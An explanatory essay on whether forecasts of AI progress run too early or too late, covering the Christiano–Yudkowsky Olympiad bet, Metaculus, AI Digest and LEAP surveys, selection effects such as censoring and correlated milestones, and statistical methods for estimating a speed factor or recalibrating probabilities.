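Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already disagreed publicly about the Mathematical Olympiad. They disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, and in November 2021 they looked for an event to which they gave different probabilities. They settled on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano recorded the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

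No money was at stake. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two men equally would have reason to trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's. If no AI won gold, the odds would favor Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano later added that nobody needed to update this much, because neither man had thought about the question for long.

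In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but he too had thought the event unlikely. Others had thought it more likely. One commenter on the post gave 30%, and a trader who thought the market's early price of 58% far too high stopped selling at 40%. In the same year as the post, the tournament's superforecasters gave 2.3%, although the terms of their question differed.

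Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. A forecaster with the same spread as the one in the running example would get the same change by dividing every waiting time by about 1.5. Christiano added that the change would be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems. In 2025, no system solved the hardest problem.

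In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, and thinks the medal is little evidence of new capabilities. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 five were easy or medium and the sixth was exceptionally hard. Only one other Olympiad since 2000, when Chen's ratings begin, had as many easy or medium problems. Two months earlier, a Google system had already solved a somewhat harder problem from the American national competition.

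The milestone therefore came in 2025 and not later partly because that year's exam paper was easy. This doesn't fully excuse the low forecasts, because Christiano had allowed for it. He thought at least one paper in four years would probably suit machines, so he made his probability for gold twice his probability for solving the hardest problem. If Epoch AI is right that earlier systems were already almost good enough, AI had the ability before it won the medal, which would make the forecasts look worse.

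### Metaculus

Anyone who wants to correct a Metaculus forecast can check its record on a much larger set of questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI in 2019, and by June 2023 it was possible to score 69 of them. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no evidence of bias when he pooled them all. When he separated them by subject, he found errors in opposite directions:

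- Users underestimated progress on benchmarks.
- They overestimated computing power and the number of papers published in AI subfields.
- They may have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the share of information technology in the stock market, but this could be chance.

Defenders of the correction tend to look only at the benchmark questions. Prieto doubts that some of the others measure AI progress. The computing questions included the total power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. But a skeptic can answer that benchmarks are hardly a better measure of AI's effects on the world. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT appeared or soon after, so they are weak evidence about forecasts made since.

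Prieto also found that forecasts were no worse on questions that closed about two years before the answer was known than on those that closed less than a year before. The forecasts that matter for timelines are longer, and this sample has few of them.

The users were less accurate on these questions than on others. Prieto scored each forecast on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the range of possible answers gets zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the numerical questions on the site. The AI questions carried prize money, so either they were harder or the money did not attract better forecasting. In late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier set of AI questions. Their forecasts scored 1.77 and again showed no bias.

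Metaculus disputed a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were close to chance. It reported a Brier score of 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50%, and said its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. Its analysis covered 152 resolved AI questions, and its forecasts on them were still worse than the site's average.

The gap between Metaculus's accuracy on AI questions and on all questions depends on which forecast is scored. A year before resolution, the plain community forecast had a Brier score of 0.254 on AI questions and 0.145 on all questions. The separately published "Metaculus prediction" scored 0.107 on AI questions and 0.111 on all questions. Only 13 AI questions had been open long enough for this comparison, too few to settle the matter.

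### AI Digest's survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began asking its readers to predict how AI would progress in 2025. It received 421 responses, mostly from people who came through its newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030, twelve years before the median in the latest AI Impacts survey. This group therefore seemed less likely than most to underestimate progress.

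Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. For three of the benchmarks below, the starting score includes o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 equals a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in Python software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
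| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On Epoch AI's corrected figures, the forecasters were about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Epoch had concluded that they were mostly right, with Cybench as the one clear exception. That was a fair reading before Epoch corrected the OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%.

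The forecasters' reasons help explain their errors. On Cybench, some expected AI companies not to publicize high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would draw unwelcome scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, many guessed close to 90% because they thought that companies train their models specifically for the benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing.

The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, though this was partly luck. Roughly a third of the forecasters answered before o3 was announced, and their median was about 30% too low. The median of those who answered later was about 10% too high. This shift after a single announcement is what one would expect if forecasters were reacting to the latest news rather than showing a constant bias.

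Some participants also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the answer. These ranges contained it 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

Revenue was the largest miss. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but the companies' revenue grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion, and the outdated figure accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between forecast and result. Revenue is closer to AI's effects on the world than test scores are, so a defender of the correction could reasonably treat this miss as more important than the benchmark results. But the forecasters also expected far more public concern about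 AI than there was.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. The median forecast probability of an increase was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before that question could resolve. OpenAI sets these ratings itself, so they partly reflect its own policy.

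Accurate benchmark forecasts evidently fit with both early and late timelines. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that people can agree on how fast scores will rise but disagree about what high scores mean. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, since the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, one could naively conclude that the world is on track for their median HLMI date of 2030. But the forecasters who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, and the difference was well within chance.

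The 2026 survey closed in January and covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, among other subjects. It cannot be scored until the end of the year, because its answers depend on where things stand then. Individual forecasters have started checking their own predictions. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) graded a set of mid-January forecasts five months before they were due. By early March, the forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked too conservative. So did a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, although that case proved more ambiguous. An early check like this has the same skew as the early grading of the 2022 survey list.

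### LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the panel's first three waves, the institute found no discernible differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. If that is right, the shortage of company staff in the AI Impacts survey may matter less than its organizers fear.

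In the eighth wave of its survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the gain that the median expert expected by the end of the year had come before the survey closed. The institute notes that the result was within the range of the median predictions.

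The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. They expected the horizon to slightly more than double in the last eight months of 2026, but their median date for reaching eight hours, a little more than one further doubling, was 2030. They may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them. If they didn't compare them, the 2030 date is a better target for correction than the 2026 figure, because it conflicts with their own near-term forecast.

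The panel has drawn criticism for how it words some questions. An early survey wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality. The institute first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that it would happen. But a forecaster might be certain that the rapid scenario won't happen and still expect a quarter of the panel to choose it, because some panelists judge the match generously. After readers pointed this out, the institute revised its report to describe the figure as a share of the panel.

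The eighth wave's AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are not comparable with the median in the running example. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' probability reaches 50% only around 2057. The panel might also agree that AGI exists some time after it is built.

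LEAP also has a question closer to transformative AI, based on the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave a 35% chance that AI will have reached level 9 or 10 by 2040. The forecaster in the running example gives about a 44% chance of transformative AI by the end of that year. Between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who had the poorest record on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. The experts' 35% is well above the roughly 20% that their answers on AGI imply for 2039, so they seem to think that AI could transform the world before it can do nearly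 all professional work.

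## Deciding which misses to count

The surveys and tournaments include milestones that came early, milestones that came late and forecasts that were about right, so any estimate of the bias depends on which ones we count. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts count of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI as of 2018, and mentions 19 surveys on the subject, the earliest from 1972. Anyone could pick a convincing set of misses in either direction from a pool that size. Few people do so on purpose. More often the list is lopsided from the start, because people have forgotten some milestones, and others cannot yet count as late because their forecast dates have not passed.

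### Early arrivals come first

Suppose a forecaster predicts the chances of 100 milestones perfectly. Each milestone that hasn't happened yet has about a 6.7% chance of happening in any given year, which gives it an even chance of happening within ten years. The probability that a milestone has happened after *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/10). After five years this is 29%, so about 29 of the 100 should have happened.

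All 29 came before their median date, because the median dates are still five years away, and none of the other 71 can be late until then. A critic who looks only at what has happened will count 29 early arrivals and no late ones. He will also find that the 29 took about 2.4 years on average, against a forecast of ten, and may conclude that AI is progressing four times as fast as she expected, even though she has made no mistake.

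Statisticians call this censoring. Some milestones have not happened yet, so their full delay is unknown. The distortion fades slowly. Twenty years after the forecasts, 75 of the 100 milestones have happened, 50 of them before the median date and 25 after it. Counting only those 75 still gives twice as many early milestones as late ones, although exactly half of all 100 were early.

The solution to this is to keep all 100 milestones on the list and compare the number expected to have happened by now with the number that has. Each forecast implies a probability that its milestone would have happened by the grading date, and adding up those probabilities gives the expected number. Here the forecaster expected 29 milestones to have happened, and 29 had. If AI had progressed 1.5 times as fast as she forecast, about 41 would have happened. Chance alone moves the count by about five either way,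 so 100 unrelated milestones would probably be enough to detect a bias of that size after five years. A list of 32 might not be, because the counts at the forecast speed and the faster speed would be about 9 and 13, and chance moves them by two or three.

In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) encountered censoring in real data and concluded that the Metaculus crowd had, if anything, expected AI progress too soon. Metaculus had 41 AI questions that asked for a date, and seven had resolved. Six of the seven resolved early, five of those before the date by which the crowd had given them a 25% chance. Taken alone, these seven questions appear to be strong evidence that the crowd expected progress too late. But of all 41 questions, the crowd had given 11 at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of Dillon's analysis. Even the lowest probabilities consistent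 with his figures imply that nearly six of the 11 should have resolved, and only four had. Of the other 30, three had resolved, which could be too many or too few depending on whether the crowd had given them 1% each or 20%. Dillon hesitated to put much weight on so few questions, one of which perhaps should have resolved and had not.

Censoring makes early arrivals look common, but it doesn't explain why so many came extremely early. However long one waits, only about a tenth of a calibrated panel's milestones should arrive before their 10% dates, which is about three on a list of 32. On the 2022 AI Impacts list, eight had done so within about a year. If the milestones were unrelated, a calibrated panel would have eight or more such arrivals about once in 85 tries.

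That figure needs adjusting, because AI had already done three of the tasks when the survey went out. Without them, the list has 29 tasks and five or six of these extreme misses, depending on whether the three included the one task AI did early but within the experts' interval. A calibrated panel would have five or more such misses about one time in six, and six or more about one time in 16, so the reply looks much weaker.

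But these odds overstate how likely the panel's misses would be if its forecasts were sound. A tenth of the tasks should eventually beat their 10% dates, and a smaller share should do so within a single year. If the experts gave each task a 3% chance of arriving by the time Alexander graded the list, five or more arrivals would be roughly a one-in-600 event. The 3% is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. All of these odds also treat the tasks as unrelated, which they weren't, since ChatGPT achieved five of them.

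### Milestones that fall together

The 2022 experts missed all five of those tasks at once because they did not foresee ChatGPT, and links of this kind make the count of arrivals much more variable. If every pair of the 100 perfectly forecast milestones had a correlation of 0.2, a modest link, the variance of the count would rise by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.2, or about 21, and the ordinary scatter would go from about 5 either way to about 21. Anything between 8 and 50 arrivals after five years would then be unremarkable, so 41 arrivals would no longer be evidence of a bias. A longer list would barely help, because at a correlation of 0.2 even an endless list carries no more information than five unrelated milestones. Nobody has measured the real correlation between AI milestones, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

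Dependence between questions weakens evidence against the correction just as much. Dillon also looked at 41 Metaculus questions of the form "will this development occur by this date?" The median forecasts implied that about 17 or 18 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. Given those forecasts, the chance of 11 or fewer was only 2.5% if the questions were unrelated. He still called this weak evidence that the crowd expected too much, partly because a general slowdown in AI would have affected many of the questions at once. The result also depended on whose forecasts he used, since the chance rose to 25% with those of the more cautious users, at the 25th percentile.

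Grouping milestones that were reached through the same development, and counting each group once, can easily mislead. Alexander graded six tasks on the 2016 AI Impacts list as early and six as late. Four of the early ones came from language models: writing Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer and explaining game moves. Counting these as one group leaves three early items (language models, video and transcription). Three of the late tasks were games, and counting those as one group leaves four late items (games, laundry, phone banking and translation). The forecasts now look slightly too optimistic.

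But phone banking and translation are language tasks. If they join the language group, it contains four early tasks and two late ones, so it counts as early. The list then has three early groups and two late ones, and the forecasts look slightly too cautious. Moving the explanation of game moves into the games group doesn't change this result. The first grouping was biased because it grouped tasks by the breakthrough behind them. Tasks that AI hasn't managed have no breakthrough to share, so each one counted as a separate failure. Grouping tasks by subject before looking at the outcomes avoids this problem.

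Defenders of the correction can fairly point out that dependence between misses makes the estimate of bias less certain, not smaller. If forecasters missed one enormous development by years, the list should show one large miss, and the true bias could as easily be larger than the average miss as smaller.

### What people choose to ask

Researchers tend to write benchmarks for skills that current systems lack but the next ones might acquire, and companies then train their models with those benchmarks in mind. MMLU, one of the tests in Steinhardt's contest, came out in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts roughly 90%. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to distinguish them. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. A list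 of forecasting questions about benchmarks therefore mostly covers the parts of AI that move fastest, and a bias estimated from it may be too large for AI as a whole.

In the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analyzed, forecasts for benchmarks were too low, but overestimates on other subjects offset them. When a forecast was too high, the result was more likely to fall below the forecasters' 10th percentile than between their 10th percentile and their median. Counting only the benchmark questions therefore leaves out some very large overestimates.

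Some misses are worth excluding because paper counts and supercomputer rankings are weak measures of what AI can do. But such a reason is convincing only if someone gives it before seeing where the misses are. Benchmark misses also don't all go in the same direction. Forecasters in the 2025 AI Digest survey overestimated progress on one of five benchmarks.

People stop using a benchmark when AI has solved it, but also when they lose interest in it, and few go back to collect the misses on benchmarks dropped for lack of interest. Dillon found questions on which performance had improved less than expected, apparently because nobody had tried. Another question asked how many computers would pass a certain speed on a benchmark called Graph500, so forecasters had to guess whether people would still be using the benchmark as well as how fast computers would become. Retiring solved benchmarks, by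 contrast, hides underestimates. A list compiled today from the benchmarks now in use would leave out MMLU, on which forecasters made one of the best-documented underestimates.

The simplest protection is to use a complete set of questions written before the answers were known. The 2016 survey is unusually good for this. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reported the survey in 2017, pointed out that experts expected many of the milestones within ten years, so the list could later be used to test the experts' reliability. Grace's team also included tasks in robotics and games, where progress was slower than in text.

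### What people remember

Most people who say that AI has repeatedly surprised the experts are relying on memory or press coverage, and a surprise makes a better story than a predicted advance that didn't arrive on time. The press called ChatGPT "shocking" and "breathtaking", but a question on a forecasting site that closes with nothing to report doesn't get that kind of coverage.

Some failures are never recorded because nobody resolves the question. After Dillon published his analysis, someone who had written many of the overdue AI questions on Metaculus told him that he meant to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but eighteen months later he hadn't. It isn't known how those questions would have resolved. They probably include more developments that didn't happen than ones that did, because a development that happens usually produces an announcement that someone can link to, while confirming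 that something didn't happen requires a volunteer to check.

A Planned Obsolescence post about language models addressed this doubt. It concluded that press coverage was right to describe a world taken by surprise, because most experts had been surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks journalists invented the surprise. It doesn't help with the failures that people have forgotten, because it starts from a development that everyone already knew was remarkable. The post also urged experts to register their forecasts for 2024 and 2025, which does help, because a written forecast doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

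People's memories of their own forecasts are unreliable too. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, warn that people misremember themselves as having been right, and that past events seem inevitable in hindsight. The first error can hide misses, as when a researcher wrongly believes that she saw ChatGPT coming. The second can make misses look worse than they were, as when a critic to whom ChatGPT now seems obvious judges the experts of 2022 too harshly. Armstrong and colleagues recommend using only what a forecaster wrote at the time and ignoring later explanations.

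### The founders' promises

The founders of AI made the opposite mistake from the 2022 panel. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources for many of their forecasts in a historical review for Open Philanthropy.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
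| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines will design better machines, and science will advance explosively | 1978 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine that far surpasses the cleverest human | 1984 to 2004 |

Simon's chess forecast is the easiest to score. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, so what Simon expected to take ten years took forty. The mathematician Good pushed his date back as it approached. In 1962 he expected the great change in 1978, and in 1970 he expected it in about 1994.

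The earliest known survey of experts leaned the same way, though less strongly. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of them expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and another 32% within 50, so a majority gave dates that had passed by 2022. (Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, print smaller percentages for the same poll, but theirs add up to 62 and are probably head counts.)

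More recently, the 2016 panel expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, and Alexander found that they still couldn't in 2023. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service in 2021, but it did not. Ford had a product to promote and gave no probability, so its announcement is hard to score as a forecast. Anyone who leaves out such announcements should also leave out AI companies' announcements about their own future models, including the ones that came true.

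A list of missed forecasts that started in 1957 would make forecasters look far too optimistic about the speed of AI, one that started in 2016 would show hardly any bias, and one that started in 2022 would make them look far too cautious. Defenders of the correction say that only the recent period matters, because the methods behind today's systems have little in common with those of the 1960s. This is reasonable, but weaker than it sounds, because enthusiasts in earlier periods also had new methods and reasons to think that this time was different.

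The early forecasts are also poor evidence for the skeptics, for reasons Muehlhauser gives. People often quote them out of context. When Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, he added that people would keep an economic advantage in some manual jobs, in unstructured problem solving and in face-to-face services. The most famous forecast, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 *Life* article that attributed it to Minsky. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

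The collection of early forecasts isn't a fair sample of opinion either. Most early papers on AI contain no forecast of when machines would match people, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date. Of the 65 individual forecasts in the best-known collection, 46 come from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews from 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the collection had social ties to the futurists, and Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from another community would have found different forecasts.

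Old forecasts are also hard to score. Open Philanthropy looked at forecasts made ten or more years ahead and had trouble learning much from them, because most were too vague to judge, few stated a degree of confidence and there was usually no simple baseline for comparison. In an extreme example, a 1978 article reported that John McCarthy, another of AI's founders, thought household robots were between five and 500 years away. Only a household robot before about 1983 could have proved him wrong in his lifetime.

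The founders' record may even support the case for correction. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come within a few decades, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. In 1984, at the height of a new boom, senior researchers on a panel warned one another against repeating those failures. Researchers who remember such failures for decades could easily become too cautious, which would explain why the field's predicted dates were too early in the 1960s and too late in 2022. If so, the bias can reverse once people notice it, and a correction based on the 2022 bias may not apply to later forecasts.

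Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was one of the more skeptical AI scientists of his time, and in 1963 he thought that good machine translation would need significant innovation. Yet in the same year he wrote of predictions about technology that "our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative," because people extend trends in straight lines while technology grows exponentially. This is close to the reasoning behind today's correction. Using it to move Good's predicted date of 1978 earlier would have made a forecast that was already too early even less accurate.

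### Whose forecasts

Even within one period, the choice of forecasters can decide whether a forecast counts as too early or too late. Müller and Bostrom sent their survey to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Of the people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% answered, compared with 10% of the members of a Greek association of AI researchers. The conference group's median date for HLMI was 2040, while the Greek researchers and the 100 most-cited AI authors both gave 2050. Because the conference group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, the combined median was also 2040. If HLMI arrives in 2045, the combined median will have been five years too early and the most-cited authors' median five years too late.

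Choosing the best-qualified forecasters doesn't solve the problem. In 1955 four scientists, including McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, predicted that the field's optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues think that by any reasonable standard the scientists should have been more reliable, but that Dreyfus was. Someone weighting forecasters by expertise in 1965 would therefore have given more weight to the less reliable ones.

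The usual alternative is to keep only forecasters with good track records, but this is circular if those records come from the same forecasts used to measure the bias. Someone who drops the forecasters who were wrong about language models and then measures how much the rest underestimated progress will find very little bias. It is safer to decide whose forecasts need correcting and then use that group's earlier forecasts, including those of members who did badly.

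### A checklist

Someone who wants to build a fair list could work through these steps in order.

1. Choose the questions before looking up any outcomes, preferably by taking a complete set that someone else wrote. Decide at the same time whose forecasts count and from which years. If there is a case for two starting dates, use both and report both results.
2. Remove every task that AI had already done when the forecasters answered, whichever way its removal moves the result.
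3. Keep the questions that haven't resolved. For each one, work out the probability that the forecaster gave to its happening by the grading date, add up the probabilities, and compare the total with the number that happened. Grade overdue questions instead of dropping them.
4. Write down the grading rule. It should say whether a task counts when a laboratory could do it or only when one has done it in public, and what to do with technicalities. One of Dillon's questions required a journal submission, and a system met the technical conditions without anyone submitting it.
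5. Get someone other than the forecaster to do the grading. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, they found the predictions surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate. Graders who haven't seen the forecast dates are better still.
6. Sort related milestones into groups by subject before grading them, with the failures in the same groups as the successes. Then calculate the result with and without the groups. If the two disagree, the list is too small to settle the direction of the bias.

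## Estimating the size of the bias

With a fair list of forecasts and outcomes, a forecaster can estimate the size of the bias. She can compare the waiting times she forecast with the actual ones to get a speed factor, then divide the waiting times in her current forecasts by it. Or she can compare the probabilities she stated with how often the events happened.

### The speed factor

The usual measure of a forecast's error is the log miss, ln(forecast wait ÷ actual wait), which is positive when a milestone arrives early. Taking logarithms lets equal proportional errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives two milestones a median wait of ten years each, and one arrives after five years and the other after twenty. The ratios of forecast to actual wait are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 and make the forecaster look biased. The natural logarithms of the ratios are 0.69 and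 −0.69, which average zero.

Ratios also matter when forecasting benchmark scores. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that his early forecasts were too low partly because he did not realize that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

If every milestone on the list has arrived, the speed factor is simply *e* raised to the average log miss. If some have not, their actual waits are unknown and there is nothing to average. Medical statisticians have the same problem when some patients outlive a study, and they handle it with an accelerated failure-time model. For AI milestones the model is

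ln *T*ᵢ = ln *m*ᵢ − β + σᵢεᵢ

Here *T*ᵢ is the actual wait for milestone *i*, *m*ᵢ is the median wait the forecaster gave, σᵢ is the spread of her distribution on the log scale, and εᵢ is random scatter that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The bias is β, and the speed factor is *k* = *e*^β. If *k* is 2, milestones typically take half as long as she expected.

Maximum likelihood picks the β that makes the observed record most probable. Each milestone adds one term to the total:

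- A milestone reached after *t*ᵢ years adds ln φ(*z*ᵢ) − ln(σᵢ*t*ᵢ), where *z*ᵢ = (ln *t*ᵢ − ln *m*ᵢ + β)/σᵢ and φ is the height of the bell curve.
- A milestone still unreached after *c*ᵢ years adds ln[1 − Φ((ln *c*ᵢ − ln *m*ᵢ + β)/σᵢ)], the log of the probability that the wait is longer than *c*ᵢ.

The second term gives an unreached milestone little influence early on and a lot once it is overdue. Take a milestone with a median wait of ten years and a spread of 0.5. After four years, the chance that it is still unreached is 97% if there is no bias and 85% if the speed factor is 1.5, so not having reached it is almost no evidence either way. After twenty years, the chances are 8% and 1.4%, so not having reached it favors no bias by about six to one. For the perfect forecaster with 100 milestones, this kind of fit gives a speed factor of about 1, whereas using only the 29 arrivals gave 4.

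The 2016 AI Impacts survey is complete enough to try this on. Levermore lists the median 10%, 50% and 90% waits for all 32 tasks and whether AI had achieved each by February 2023, but not when. Without dates, an achieved task adds the log of the probability that it would arrive by February 2023, instead of a log density. The best-fitting speed factor is about 1.15, meaning AI moved slightly faster than the panel expected. The record is about nine times as probable with this factor as with 1.5, but less than twice as probable as with no bias. The 95% range would be about 0.9 to 1.5 if the tasks were unrelated, but they were related, so the true range is wider.

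In Levermore's stretching test, any change to the dates made the forecasts worse. This smooth fit supports the correction slightly more because it doesn't depend on which dates fall just before or after a cutoff. It still assumes that one factor applies to every task. AI was ahead of the panel's dates in some fields and behind them in others, so 1.15 may not describe any of them well.

### Recalibrating the probabilities

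The second method doesn't need waiting times. It compares the forecaster's stated probabilities with how often the events happened at each level, then replaces the stated probability with the observed frequency. If events she gave a 20% chance happened 35% of the time, her next forecast of 20% becomes 35%.

The methods for doing this differ in how flexible the correction is. Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for machine-learning classifiers, has two parameters. It converts each probability to log odds, multiplies by one number, adds another and converts back. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so a higher stated probability never maps to a lower corrected one. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) extended the idea to forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as a date. Its method finds the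 probability that each past forecast gave to a result no higher than the actual one. If a forecaster gave each milestone a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, and half of them arrived by then, her old 20% date becomes her new median.

Researchers who recalibrate a neural network have thousands of outcomes to fit. Levermore's table has only 32, and fitting a staircase to it by isotonic regression gives strange results. Six of the 20 forecasts he rounded to 10% came true, as did three of the seven at 50% and the only one at 90%. This method would therefore turn every 10% into 30%, every 50% into 43%, and, because of a single poker program, every 90% into 100%.

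More questions would help, but many are needed. For events that happen about 10% of the time, estimating the true frequency with a standard error of five percentage points takes 36 unrelated questions at that probability level alone.

So a short list can support one parameter, or perhaps two. A speed factor is in fact a recalibration with one parameter. If the forecaster's distribution is lognormal, dividing all her waits by *k* turns a probability *p* into *p*′ according to

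Φ⁻¹(*p*′) = Φ⁻¹(*p*) + ln(*k*)/σ

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The smaller the spread, the larger the effect. With a speed factor of 1.5, a 30% chance becomes 45% for a forecaster whose spread is 1, and 61% for one whose spread is 0.5. Two people with the same record and the same stated 30% can therefore need quite different corrections.

### Too late or too narrow

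If a milestone arrives before the date by which a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, her forecasts may be too late, which calls for shifting them earlier, or too confident, which calls only for widening their ranges.

Dividing each log miss by the forecaster's stated spread separates bias from overconfidence. If she is well calibrated, the results average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1. Dates that are too late raise the average, and overconfidence raises the standard deviation. The table below gives the shares of milestones that would arrive before her 10% date, before her median and after her 90% date, once all have arrived.

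| Forecaster | Before 10% date | Before median | After 90% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well calibrated | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Too late by one standard deviation | 39% | 84% | 1% |
| Stated spread half what it should be | 26% | 50% | 26% |
| Both errors | 44% | 69% | 13% |

The first column is high in all three faulty cases, so it can't be used to tell the errors apart. The last column can, but it fills up last because it takes the longest to know that a milestone is very late. So people who grade a list early tend to find that the forecasts were too late, when they may only have been too narrow.

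Questions about a score on a fixed date don't have this problem. If a forecaster's only error is making her intervals too narrow, outcomes that miss them should fall above and below equally often. The chance that *n* independent misses all fall on the same side is then 2^(1−*n*), which is one half for two misses and one in 16 for five.

Todd scored five formal forecasts that he began making in August 2025, and two results fell outside his intervals. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, and AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were too low, but two misses would fall in the same direction half the time if he were merely overconfident. The misses may also be related, because he had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would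 last and often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.
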